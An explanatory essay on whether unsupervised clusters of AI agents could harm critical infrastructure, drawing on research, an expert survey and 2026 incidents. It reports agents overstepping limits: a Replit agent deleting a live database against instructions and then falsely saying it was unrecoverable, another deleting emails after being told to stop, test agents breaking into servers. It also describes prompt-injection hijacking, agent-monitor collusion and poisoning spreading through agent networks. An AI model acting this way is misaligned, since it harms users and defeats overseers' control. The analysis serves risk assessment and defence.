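# Unsupervised groups of AI agents and the risk of serious harm to critical infrastructure

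## What agent clusters are and how they could harm infrastructure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal set by a person. Companies now run agents in groups, often without a person monitoring them. Some AI researchers and executives fear that such a group could seriously harm systems that a whole society depends on, for instance by cutting off power or water, and some of them want limits on how far agents may act alone. The fear became prominent after July 2026, when agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* recounts the incident. Judging the risk requires knowing how both agents and infrastructure such as waterworks and power grids work,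 since the agents' actions would have to affect that infrastructure to cause the harm.

### Agents, clusters and supervision

An AI agent can take actions, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and plans the next step, until it reaches the goal or fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the tools that agents use.

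An agent cluster, often called a "swarm" in news reports, is a number of AI agents that run at the same time and share a task, a platform or a means of communication. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an ordinary example, the research feature of the company's chatbot Claude. Suppose a user asks for the names of all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A lead agent plans the work, splits the question into smaller tasks and creates a subagent for each. The subagents search the web at the same time, each judging what it has found and searching again, and then send their lists back. The lead agent merges the lists and creates more subagents if gaps remain. Another agent then adds the citations. The user sees only the question and the final report. When Anthropic gave the same question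 to a single agent, the agent searched slowly, one query after another, and did not find the answer.

The plainest reason to use a cluster is speed. Anthropic had the lead agent start three to five subagents together and let each use several tools at once, which cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. Clusters also help with long tasks. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, but each subagent has its own limit, so a cluster can work through far more material than one agent. In Anthropic's internal test of its own product, a cluster outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, even though the subagents ran on a weaker model than the single agent did. However, a cluster processes about fifteen times as much text as a chat does, and much of the advantage may come from the extra computing. In Anthropic's analysis of a separate web-browsing test, the amount of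 text processed explained 80% of the variation in scores.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways of combining people with automated systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a high-impact step until somebody approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while somebody watches and can interrupt. With a human in command, somebody sets the goals and limits beforehand, and the system works within them. With humans out of the loop, nobody routinely takes part. These categories describe how an organisation designs its oversight, and practice may differ. For safety purposes, an agent is unsupervised when no person sees its actions in time to stop them. An engineer who reads the log the next morning is not supervising the agent, regardless of how the organisation designed its oversight.

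Checking every step quickly becomes impractical. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a simple comparison is two to four subagents, each using tools ten to fifteen times, so a modest question can produce sixty actions within minutes. A person who had to approve each one would lose most of the time the cluster saved. The actions are also hard to predict. Anthropic found that agents could take different paths from the same starting instructions, and that small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably. Early versions started fifty subagents for simple questions. When users complained that the agents had missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell why until they started recording every step of each run.

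Human supervisors have limits too. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that a constant stream of alerts can overload an operator, who then reacts late or misreads the one alert that matters. Some tasks also leave no time to ask anyone. Balancing the load on a power grid, for example, can require a decision within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for such tasks, provided that engineers have built in safety limits and a fallback. Whether the absence of a supervisor is a problem therefore depends on what the system can do before anyone notices.

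Groups of agents can also fail in ways that a lone agent cannot. An error can grow as agents build on each other's work. Agents that share a model or a tool may all make the same error at the same time, which engineers call a correlated failure. This matters for a utility because a backup is worth little if it fails for the same reason as the system it backs up. Bengio and colleagues cautioned in February 2026 that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited.

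### Critical infrastructure and the machines that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers life or the economy. The European Union lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and food. The United States lists sixteen, which also include dams, chemical plants and emergency services. Private companies own and run much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, so individual firms often decide where to install agents.

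These systems are critical partly because they depend on one another. Water pumps need electricity, and power companies need working communications. A failure in one system that brings down others is called a cascading failure, and such failures often spread from electricity or communications. A fault at one site could therefore cause damage well out of proportion to its size.

Most organisations in these sectors run two kinds of computer. In a water plant, the office machines that handle bills, e-mail and staff records are information technology, or IT. An operator watches tank levels on a screen, and small industrial computers called controllers open the valves and run the pumps. The screen and the controllers are operational technology, or OT, meaning computers that run a physical process. NIST, the American standards agency, writes in its 2023 guide to OT security that IT systems "manage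 data" and OT systems "control physical world".

If an office server freezes, someone restarts it and the bills go out an hour late. In the middle of water treatment, a restart may be impossible, and operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, but operational technology (OT) components last ten to fifteen, and whole systems sometimes last more than twenty, so plants keep using software that its makers no longer fix. An office puts the secrecy and accuracy of its data first, while a plant puts human safety first and then the process itself.

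Physical distance used to protect operational technology (OT). In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter essay on utilities, Hammer recalls that thirty years ago, changing how a plant dosed its chemicals meant walking into the building. Now the operator may check the plant from home, and the equipment vendor may log in from another state. These connections save labour, but each one also gives attackers a possible way in.

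*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reviewed reported uses of AI and found no explicit example of generative AI, which includes language models, in OT. Fear of causing errors was part of the reason. Older kinds of AI, which forecast demand or spot anomalies, had been used in infrastructure for years. But in May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) wrote that agents were increasingly part of "mission-critical environments", a phrase that covers more than OT. A bank's payment system, for example, is mission-critical and consists entirely of IT, and an agent could do grave harm there without controlling any physical equipment.

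### From intrusion to physical harm

Attackers who break into a water company's computers still have much more to do before they can stop its water. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), which security specialists still use as a guide, describes an attack on industrial controls as a campaign, a series of efforts to gain access and then gather enough information to produce an effect. It divides a campaign into two parts, roughly the intrusion and the attack on the industrial process. For a plant with an office network and an OT network, the path has five stages.

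1. Entry into one of the organisation's computers.
2. Movement inside the office network.
3. Crossing from the office network into OT.
4. Changing the physical process.
5. Defeating the safety systems and manual control.

Each stage of an attack has its own obstacle. NIST recommends that no traffic pass directly between the two networks and that staff use a separate login for each. An intruder who gets across must then understand the particular plant well enough to change its process. TechTarget's *ICS kill chain* adds that the intruder must do this without disturbing the plant's many sensors and controls. The last obstacles are the staff and the safety systems, which are meant to prevent a dangerous state. NIST advises plants to keep the ability to fall back from full automation to manual operation. If operators catch and reverse a change to the process, it may interrupt service for a few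 hours. Lasting damage or injury becomes more likely if the staff and safety systems also fail.

For this reason, Assante and Lee think that control networks are easier to defend than office IT, according to New America's *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a summary of their paper. Their argument assumes that the network is well designed, and it dates from 2015, when the attackers were people.

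The five stages describe an outsider who starts from nothing. An agent that the water company itself installed may start much further along. If engineers have connected it to the pump controls, it does not need to break in or cross between networks, so the first three obstacles do not apply. Bengio and colleagues write that the harm an agent could do depends partly on how critical the system is, what the agent can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. They are discussing far more extreme scenarios, in which AI systems escape human control entirely, but the same three factors apply to a water plant. An agent that can only read the tank levels might write a wrong report, but if it also has permission to set the pump speeds, its error could empty the tank.

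### Routes to harm

Harm to infrastructure could come about in four ways, and a single water company is enough to illustrate them.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes by using agents. For example, a criminal group might set a cluster to attack several hundred water companies at once and demand money from each one whose systems it enters. Of the four routes, misuse has the most official evidence. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports on a 30 November 2026 alert in which CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents where attackers used agent-based tools against government bodies and infrastructure organisations. CISA did not give the number of incidents, but it judged that the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets without introducing new techniques.

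In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the victim's own agent. Suppose a water company has an agent that reads suppliers' web pages and orders spare parts. An outsider hides an instruction in one of those pages, and the agent treats it as a command and sends the outsider a plan of the pumping network. This technique, called prompt injection, is hard to defend against because the hidden text sits in material that neither the company nor the agent's developer controls. Hijacking is a form of misuse because a person intends the harm, but fixing the problem is partly up to the company that gave the agent its access.

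Agents can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. For example, the company might use a cluster to schedule maintenance, with one agent for each pumping station. Because the agents all run on the same model, they could all misread the same ambiguous date and take every station offline on the same night, without any of them exceeding its permissions. A single agent responsible for one station would have taken only that station offline.

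An unauthorised action is a step outside an agent's permitted scope that the agent takes to complete its assigned task. Suppose an agent is assigned to lower the electricity bill for the pumps but is only permitted to recommend a schedule. It finds an engineer's login in a shared folder and uses it to change the schedule directly, and a reservoir runs low. Nobody wanted that result, but it differs from a slip like the misread date because the agent got past a limit that was there to stop it. The harm is the same whether or not the agent "wanted" anything.

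Mistakes and unauthorised actions both count as accidents, because no person intended the harm. Crichton and colleagues similarly divide AI risk to infrastructure into malicious use and system failure. The distinction matters for policy because rules on what companies may let their agents do could prevent many accidents, but would do much less to stop a criminal who runs his own agents.

Real incidents are less clear-cut than these examples, and accounts of them often mix what people did, what agents did and what might have happened. Four questions help to separate these. The first is who, if anyone, intended the harm. A company that tests agents on simulated break-ins intends them to attack the simulation, but does not intend them to attack a stranger's servers.

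"AI-driven attack" can mean that agents found their own way through a network, or that a person chose the target, made the decisions and used a model to write some of the code. Only the first kind of attack is good evidence about what unsupervised agents can do.

NIST divides the damage into physical effects, such as injury or broken equipment, the economic losses that follow them, and the loss of public confidence. A case that ended at the second of the five stages should not count as if it had reached the fifth, even though a headline might use "breach of critical infrastructure" for both a stolen password and a town without water.

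A person who noticed, a barrier between networks, a safety system, or the agents' own incompetence may have stopped it. Incompetence is the least comforting of these explanations, because better models would remove it.

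## The argument against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people hand over to an agent, the more risk they run. Four researchers at Hugging Face published it in February 2025, seventeen months before the attack on their company's servers. The paper deals mainly with individual agents. A conclusion about clusters and power grids also needs an account of what happens when many agents interact, which a larger group of researchers published the same month. The two papers complement each other, though neither makes the whole argument.

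### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "AI agent" for many products, which they rank by how much the model controls what the program does.

| Level | What the model decides | Illustration at a water company |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises the day's tank readings |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | Sorts an alarm as urgent or routine |
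| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what settings | Sets one pump to a speed it has chosen |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Adjusts the pumps and rereads the tank levels until the electricity bill falls |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own control program for the pumps |

They object only to the last level, which they describe as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". The last three words matter because an agent that writes a program and runs it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, creates new code but stays inside limits that somebody set. Whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on whether the sandbox contains it.

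The levels are a fair guide to how hard it is to foresee what an agent will do, but they leave out what the agent can reach and who supervises it. A utility would have to consider both, because they also affect how much harm the agent can do. An engineer might check every line that a fully autonomous agent writes, while nobody checks the router that sorts the alarms. Although the router is at the second-lowest level, it could do serious harm by filing a real alarm as routine.

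### Why handing over control would add risk

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claims under fourteen values, such as accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how greater autonomy would affect each one. More autonomy could help or harm some values. For example, an accurate agent saves more time when it can do more alone, but mistakes by an inaccurate agent build up and take longer to correct. For privacy, safety and security, they found that risk rises with autonomy.

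Their argument about security is the most concrete. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can rule out an action in advance, for instance by blocking all communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code might open a channel that nobody thought to block. On safety, they point out that individually harmless steps can add up to harm. They also worry about agents that use the same screens as a human employee. Such an agent can delete files or spend money without setting off an alarm, because its actions look like those of an authorised user.

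Mitchell and colleagues reason from mechanisms and offer no accident rates for agents at different levels of autonomy. They argue that risk rises with autonomy but don't establish how fast. A company that gives its agents more freedom may also add more safeguards, in which case the total risk might not rise.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people recognized the alarm as false only when they compared different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for putting a person between a warning and an irreversible act, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Mitchell and colleagues draw. The computers were not agents, and the people caught the error because they had a second source of information. An operator who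 sees only the agent's own summary of events has no such source and would be a much weaker safeguard.

### What changes when there are many agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues consider only risks that a single agent would not pose in the same way. They do not necessarily favour building advanced agents, and cite Mitchell and colleagues on that point, but they expect companies to build them anyway. They divide group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

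Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two versions of GPT-3.5, an already old model at the time. They trained one version to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as American rules require, and the other by moving left, following Indian convention. Two copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the two trained versions failed in 31. Each trained version had learned its own rules, so testing either one alone on its own country's roads would not have revealed the problem.

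They use "conflict" to mean any case where agents with partly different goals settle on an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for the others. Suppose two power companies each have an agent that buys reserve electricity, and in a shortage both agents hoard more than they need. The region runs short even though both agents are loyal to their owners. Making every agent obey its owner does not solve this, because the owners want different things.

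Agents collude when they cooperate in situations where people need them not to. The usual worry is about prices, and Hammond and colleagues include pricing algorithms at German petrol stations among their case studies. Collusion between an agent and its monitor is more troubling for infrastructure. If a company uses one agent to monitor another and the two work together, the company loses that safeguard without knowing it.

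It matters which of these failures a utility faces, because better models will not fix them all. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, since more capable agents could pursue the wrong outcome more effectively.

Seven risk factors underlie these failures. Agents may have different information, or be unable to make promises that others can rely on. Training and competition may favour aggressive or deceptive agents. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and groups also give attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit. The other two factors are the most relevant to infrastructure: network effects, in which a small change spreads through connected agents, and destabilising dynamics, in which agents react to one another's reactions.

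Hammond and colleagues showed how errors spread through a network by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested the model on ten factual questions per article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although nobody had tried to corrupt the text. A newer model might well lose less, but a cluster that passes instructions from agent to agent runs the same kind of risk, and there is less room for error in an instruction to a pump than in a news story.

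Deliberate corruption can spread further. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which a single doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so doubling the number of agents adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best historical example of interacting automated systems is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs bought and sold far faster than people could, and trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues use the crash to illustrate a feedback loop in which one program's sale lowers the price, which leads other programs to sell and lower it further.

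Nobody intended the crash, and no program had to malfunction for the loop to form. It is less clear how much the programs were to blame. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found the programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The crash is evidence that automated systems can jointly worsen a large loss that nobody intended, and can do so before people have worked out what is happening. But it can't be used to estimate how often modern agents would do this, partly because the programs contained no language models.

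The lesson applies more to some infrastructure systems than to others. A reservoir's level usually falls over hours, so staff have time to notice and switch to manual control. Balancing a power grid leaves no such time, so a grid resembles a stock market more closely than a waterworks does.

### One flaw in a thousand agents

Agents that share a weakness can have correlated failures even if they never interact. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents that look different to run on the same few models.

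Suppose that 1,000 pumping stations each have an agent, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error on any night. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If instead the only possible error is a flaw in the model they all share, and there is a 0.1% chance each night that something triggers it everywhere, the chance of an error is only 0.1%, but it would affect all 1,000 stations at once.

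| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | About 63% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more errors | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of agents that fail on a typical bad night | One or two | All 1,000 |

If the region can cope with nine failed stations but not with ten, independent errors would cut off its water about once in 25,000 years, and the shared flaw would cut it off about once in three years. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, but the expected damage is higher with the shared flaw because damage rises sharply once a tenth station fails.

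Real clusters would fall between these extremes. With n agents, an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(np(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)). In this example, that is 1 when the errors are independent, 3.3 when the correlation is 0.01, and about 32 when all the agents fail together. Engineers comparing two agents could therefore find their errors almost unrelated, while a thousand such agents could still make far more errors on some nights than independent agents would.

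The shared flaw is also harder to notice. Nothing goes wrong on 999 nights out of 1,000, so an operator who only counts bad nights would prefer the system in which every station can fail at once. Buying agents from several suppliers would make failures less correlated, but it could bring back the problem of the American and Indian drivers, whose rules worked separately but conflicted when they met.

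### The argument as premises

Together with the facts about infrastructure, the two papers support the following argument. The wording is a reconstruction, and each premise could be false even if the others are true.

1. Agents will sometimes make harmful mistakes or take unauthorised actions, and nobody can reduce the rate to zero. Incidents in ordinary use would support this, as would tests in which agents overstep their permissions. A reliable way to prove in advance that an agent will stay within its limits would defeat it. Mitchell and colleagues list such methods among the things that researchers still have to create.

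2. The more control people give up, the more harm an agent can do before someone stops it. The best evidence would come from running the same agents on the same tasks with and without human approval. If the supervised agents did just as much damage, perhaps because tired supervisors approved everything, this premise would fail.

3. Agents that share a model or react to one another can fail together. Engineers could test this by introducing a fault into a simulated cluster and counting how many agents it affects. If the failures stayed few and independent, that would count against the premise, at least for clusters of the same design.

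4. Clusters will have enough access to interrupt an essential service, either because a company grants it or because the agents or their users break in. Records of what utilities allow their agents to do would settle the first possibility, and investigations of intrusions into operational technology (OT) would bear on the second. If utilities kept agents to advice and paperwork, and the barriers around OT held, the danger to physical services would largely end here.

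5. Safeguards that work without a person, such as fixed permissions, separate networks and automatic shutdowns, will not reliably contain the failure. A case in which agents got past all of them and interrupted a service would be strong support. A long record of safeguards stopping real failures, including failures of many agents at once, would be strong evidence against.

6. The benefits of leaving out the supervisor do not justify the remaining risk. To defeat this, someone could point to a task where waiting for a person would do more harm than an occasional error by an agent. Grid balancing is a plausible candidate.

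If all six hold, organisations should not let groups of agents act unsupervised where they could disrupt critical infrastructure. This conclusion concerns only how agents are used, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want companies not to develop fully autonomous agents at all. To support that, they must also show that limits on use would not be enough. Their reason is that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. This is plausible for an agent that has such freedom, but much less clear for one that a competent company has confined.

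The first three premises are fairly modest because they mainly concern what can happen. Most of the disagreement is about access and safeguards, which may differ from one waterworks to the next.

### Objections and replies

Many engineers would answer that companies can bound agents, by giving them permission to do only certain things, and authenticate them, by making them prove their identity before they act. Authentication lets a company know which agent did what and cut it off. An expert in the 2026 survey described below suggested pressing the firms that carry traffic between agents to require such proof for every sensitive request. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this objection, because they think semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

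Authentication establishes who is acting, but not whether the action is sensible. A hijacked agent still has its genuine credentials. Permissions have a similar gap when the company sets them one agent at a time. In the earlier maintenance example, every agent that took its station offline stayed within its permissions.

A limit on the whole group would fix that. A simple program outside the cluster could refuse to let more than five stations go offline at once, however many agents had misread the date. This seems to me common sense for a water system, where engineers can list most of the dangerous states in advance, such as too little pressure, too much chlorine, or too many pumps off. It is harder in an office network or on the open internet, where nobody can write such a list. The objection is therefore strongest where the physical process is well understood and the agents cannot change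 the limits.

Another objection is that people make mistakes too. Mitchell and colleagues concede that agents don't get tired or hungry as human operators do, and they report the view that powerful AI could offset human error and irrationality. They reply that language models are themselves inconsistent, and that the variation adds up over many steps. A fair comparison would need error rates for people and agents doing the same job, on the worst nights as well as the average one. Even if agents made half as many errors as people, a utility could be worse off with them, because copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake together than human operators are, unless the operators all follow the same faulty manual.

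The evidence from deployed systems is also thin, as the *International AI Safety Report* cautioned in 2026. A year earlier, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Several of their experiments used models that companies have since replaced. They also say that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness, so readers cannot weigh the risks against the benefits from their report alone.

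Defenders of the argument can correctly reply that few accidents should be expected while few clusters are running, and that a shared flaw can stay hidden for years. But if the argument predicts a long period without accidents, such a period doesn't support it, and people could easily go on believing it whatever happened. Testing clusters in simulation, with faults introduced on purpose, before anyone connects them to something important would avoid this problem. Hammond and colleagues recommend tests of this kind because an agent that works well by itself can still do harm as part of a network.

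### What 272 experts expected

Because there is so little direct evidence, some researchers have turned to expert judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

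The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are, and if they take pragmatic and cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. For weapons and cyberattacks, which covers deliberate misuse, they put it at 21% in the first scenario and 12% in the second. For AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, the nearest category to loss of control, they put it at about 17% and 9%. They understood multi-agent risks in much the same way as Hammond and colleagues do, and put the chance between 5% and 10% with mitigations. This is lower than their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks and in roughly the same range as the one for loss of control.

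These figures are for catastrophes, not blackouts in general. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or several countries without power. A power cut across one city counted as minor harm, and several cities without power counted as severe. The figure for misuse covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. The categories also overlap, so an attack by a cluster of agents could fall under more than one. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If that is right, the figures for misuse and loss of control already include some of the danger from clusters.

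The experts also described different ways things could go wrong. One feared that people would lose track of millions of agents, and that society would depend on them too heavily for anyone to switch them off. Another expected many narrow agents, such as those managing a power grid, to cause a series of smaller economic and social harms, and therefore thought a single all-or-nothing disaster less likely.

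There are good reasons to treat the percentages as rough. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and that such specialists often give extreme events much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they defined catastrophe far more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The ranking is probably more informative than the numbers, but it is also dated, because the panel gave its last answers eight months before the attack on Hugging Face.

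## Deleted data and the outages of November 2026

Past accidents are firmer evidence than a survey. AI agents doing routine work have deleted data that their users wanted to keep, though each loss described here affected only one person or company. The outages of November 2026 were far larger. Within a week, failures at Microsoft, at the largest American bank and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, disrupted services for millions of people. Many people suspected AI, but the companies and officials involved traced the failures to other causes.

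### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by the company Replit. The agent had permission to change the application's live database. Lemkin said he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback tool. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

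Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI systems do what people intend, had similar trouble in February 2026. An agent program called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox and kept going when she told it to stop (Verma, *Is It Safe to Let Agents Run Amok?*, 2026). She had to stop it at the computer itself. Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which it had done with a small test inbox. According to her, the main inbox contained so much text that the program condensed its record of the conversation to make room, and left out her instruction to wait.

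Both agents could delete data, and the only restriction was an instruction in the conversation not to. That is a weak safeguard because a database or mail server carries out an agent's delete command regardless of what the user told the agent. Replit's remedy is stronger because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if it forgets its instructions.

Yue saw the deletions as they happened and ordered the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she reached the machine. A supervisor therefore needs a way to halt an agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. At a water company, that might be a switch that disconnects the agent from the pumps.

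These cases support the claim that agents sometimes make harmful mistakes, but they cannot show how often, because people post about an inbox that an agent wrecked and rarely about one that it tidied correctly. The harm was also mild by the standards of critical infrastructure. Lemkin could restore his records from a backup, but a hospital might not be able to reverse the harm to patients from a night without power.

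### Four failures and a suspicion

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, four large American organisations reported serious failures.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and the services that depend on it, worldwide | Almost 24 hours |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional control centres | Nearly 5 hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments and access to accounts | Several hours |
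| By 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | "Temporary", according to the NSA |

Apple and United Airlines had outages in the same month. The attack on Hugging Face had happened only four months earlier, which helps explain why people suspected AI. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, encouraged them when he told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", meaning superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that Mullin himself described the incidents as unrelated and was 98% certain that they were not cyberattacks. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, points to reports that automated accounts on social media were spreading the theory.

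An organisation that has just failed its customers has reasons to deny an attack, so denials alone would be weak evidence. The detailed explanations that followed are better evidence because other engineers can check whether they make sense.

### Microsoft's dormant defect

Microsoft first blamed the outage on an upgrade to its network capacity, and many early news reports repeated this. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, instead attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers, the machines that connect users to their email.

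The defect arrived with an update in July. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it made parts of a Windows process compete for the same resource under heavy load, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the tests missed the defect. After the update, the servers ran normally for more than three months.

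On 12 November, three fairly ordinary conditions coincided. Maintenance had taken about 14% of the gateway capacity out of service, Microsoft Teams had moved its traffic onto the same servers, and North America reached its busiest hours. Some servers froze. The system automatically sent their traffic to servers that still worked, which then also froze, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

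The failure accelerated because each server that went down shifted its load onto those still running. If traffic spreads evenly, losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining server by about 16%, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Microsoft had a separate mechanism to contain such failures, but Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that it also failed.

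Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back. Engineers also could not fix the problem by undoing the latest change, since the faulty one was months old. They had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install the repair, restart them again and reconnect them. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

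International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) describes disruption at hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, some staff went back to paper records, and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the economic loss at about $7 billion. An intruder would not have needed to reach any operational technology (OT) to cause this, because the hospitals depended on ordinary office software.

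Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. The company was assessing its own systems, but its finding explains the timing, the spread and the slow recovery without involving an AI agent. Automation did play a part. The software that redirected the traffic spread the failure faster than the engineers could understand it, even though it was working as designed, much as the trading programs did in 2010.

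### A router in Arkansas

The FAA's failure began with the installation of a new router. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* sets out the preliminary findings that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's network, tried to install the router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, but did not succeed and suspended the work. When he returned on 13 November, he did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. The fault kept the router from configuring itself, and the technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said.

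The installation flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network. Older equipment received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Controllers' radar and radio links became unreliable, and the FAA halted takeoffs across the country. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) calls this the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

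L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which became worse after the change from copper to fibre. Unlike a careless installation, which is a local problem, an incompatibility could recur elsewhere in a programme that will convert more than 3,600 routers. A second router, in Amarillo, Texas, which technicians had installed about three weeks earlier, also malfunctioned that day. That gives L3Harris's account some support, because it is hard to blame entirely on the work in El Dorado. Officials, however, thought that El Dorado had triggered the trouble in Amarillo.

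The agency and its contractor each have an interest in blaming the other, but both say a router flooded the network during an equipment replacement. Neither blames a rogue AI agent or an outside attacker, although either would have been a convenient excuse.

Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Some radar and radio links kept working, and critical medical, police and military flights continued. Grounding the other flights caused delays but protected people from the danger of flying with unreliable radar. L3Harris then cut off the two sites, and the FAA disabled the broadcasting function on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones.

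### The banks, the NSA and a disputed cause

The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions* quotes JPMorgan Chase as blaming a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers on its own premises. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites a Fox Business report in which an FBI official traced the failure to software that the bank had released earlier that day. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank also complained, but JPMorgan said that other banks slowed down only in transactions with JPMorgan customers. The apparent outages at several banks may therefore all have been effects of the one at JPMorgan.

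Two days later, the *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress a different explanation, that the week's outages came from attempts to fix flaws found by AI. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) reproduces much of the report, which relies on three people familiar with the conversations. One congressional official said that organisations were pushing through more patches (program changes that close security flaws) at once "than the system was designed for".

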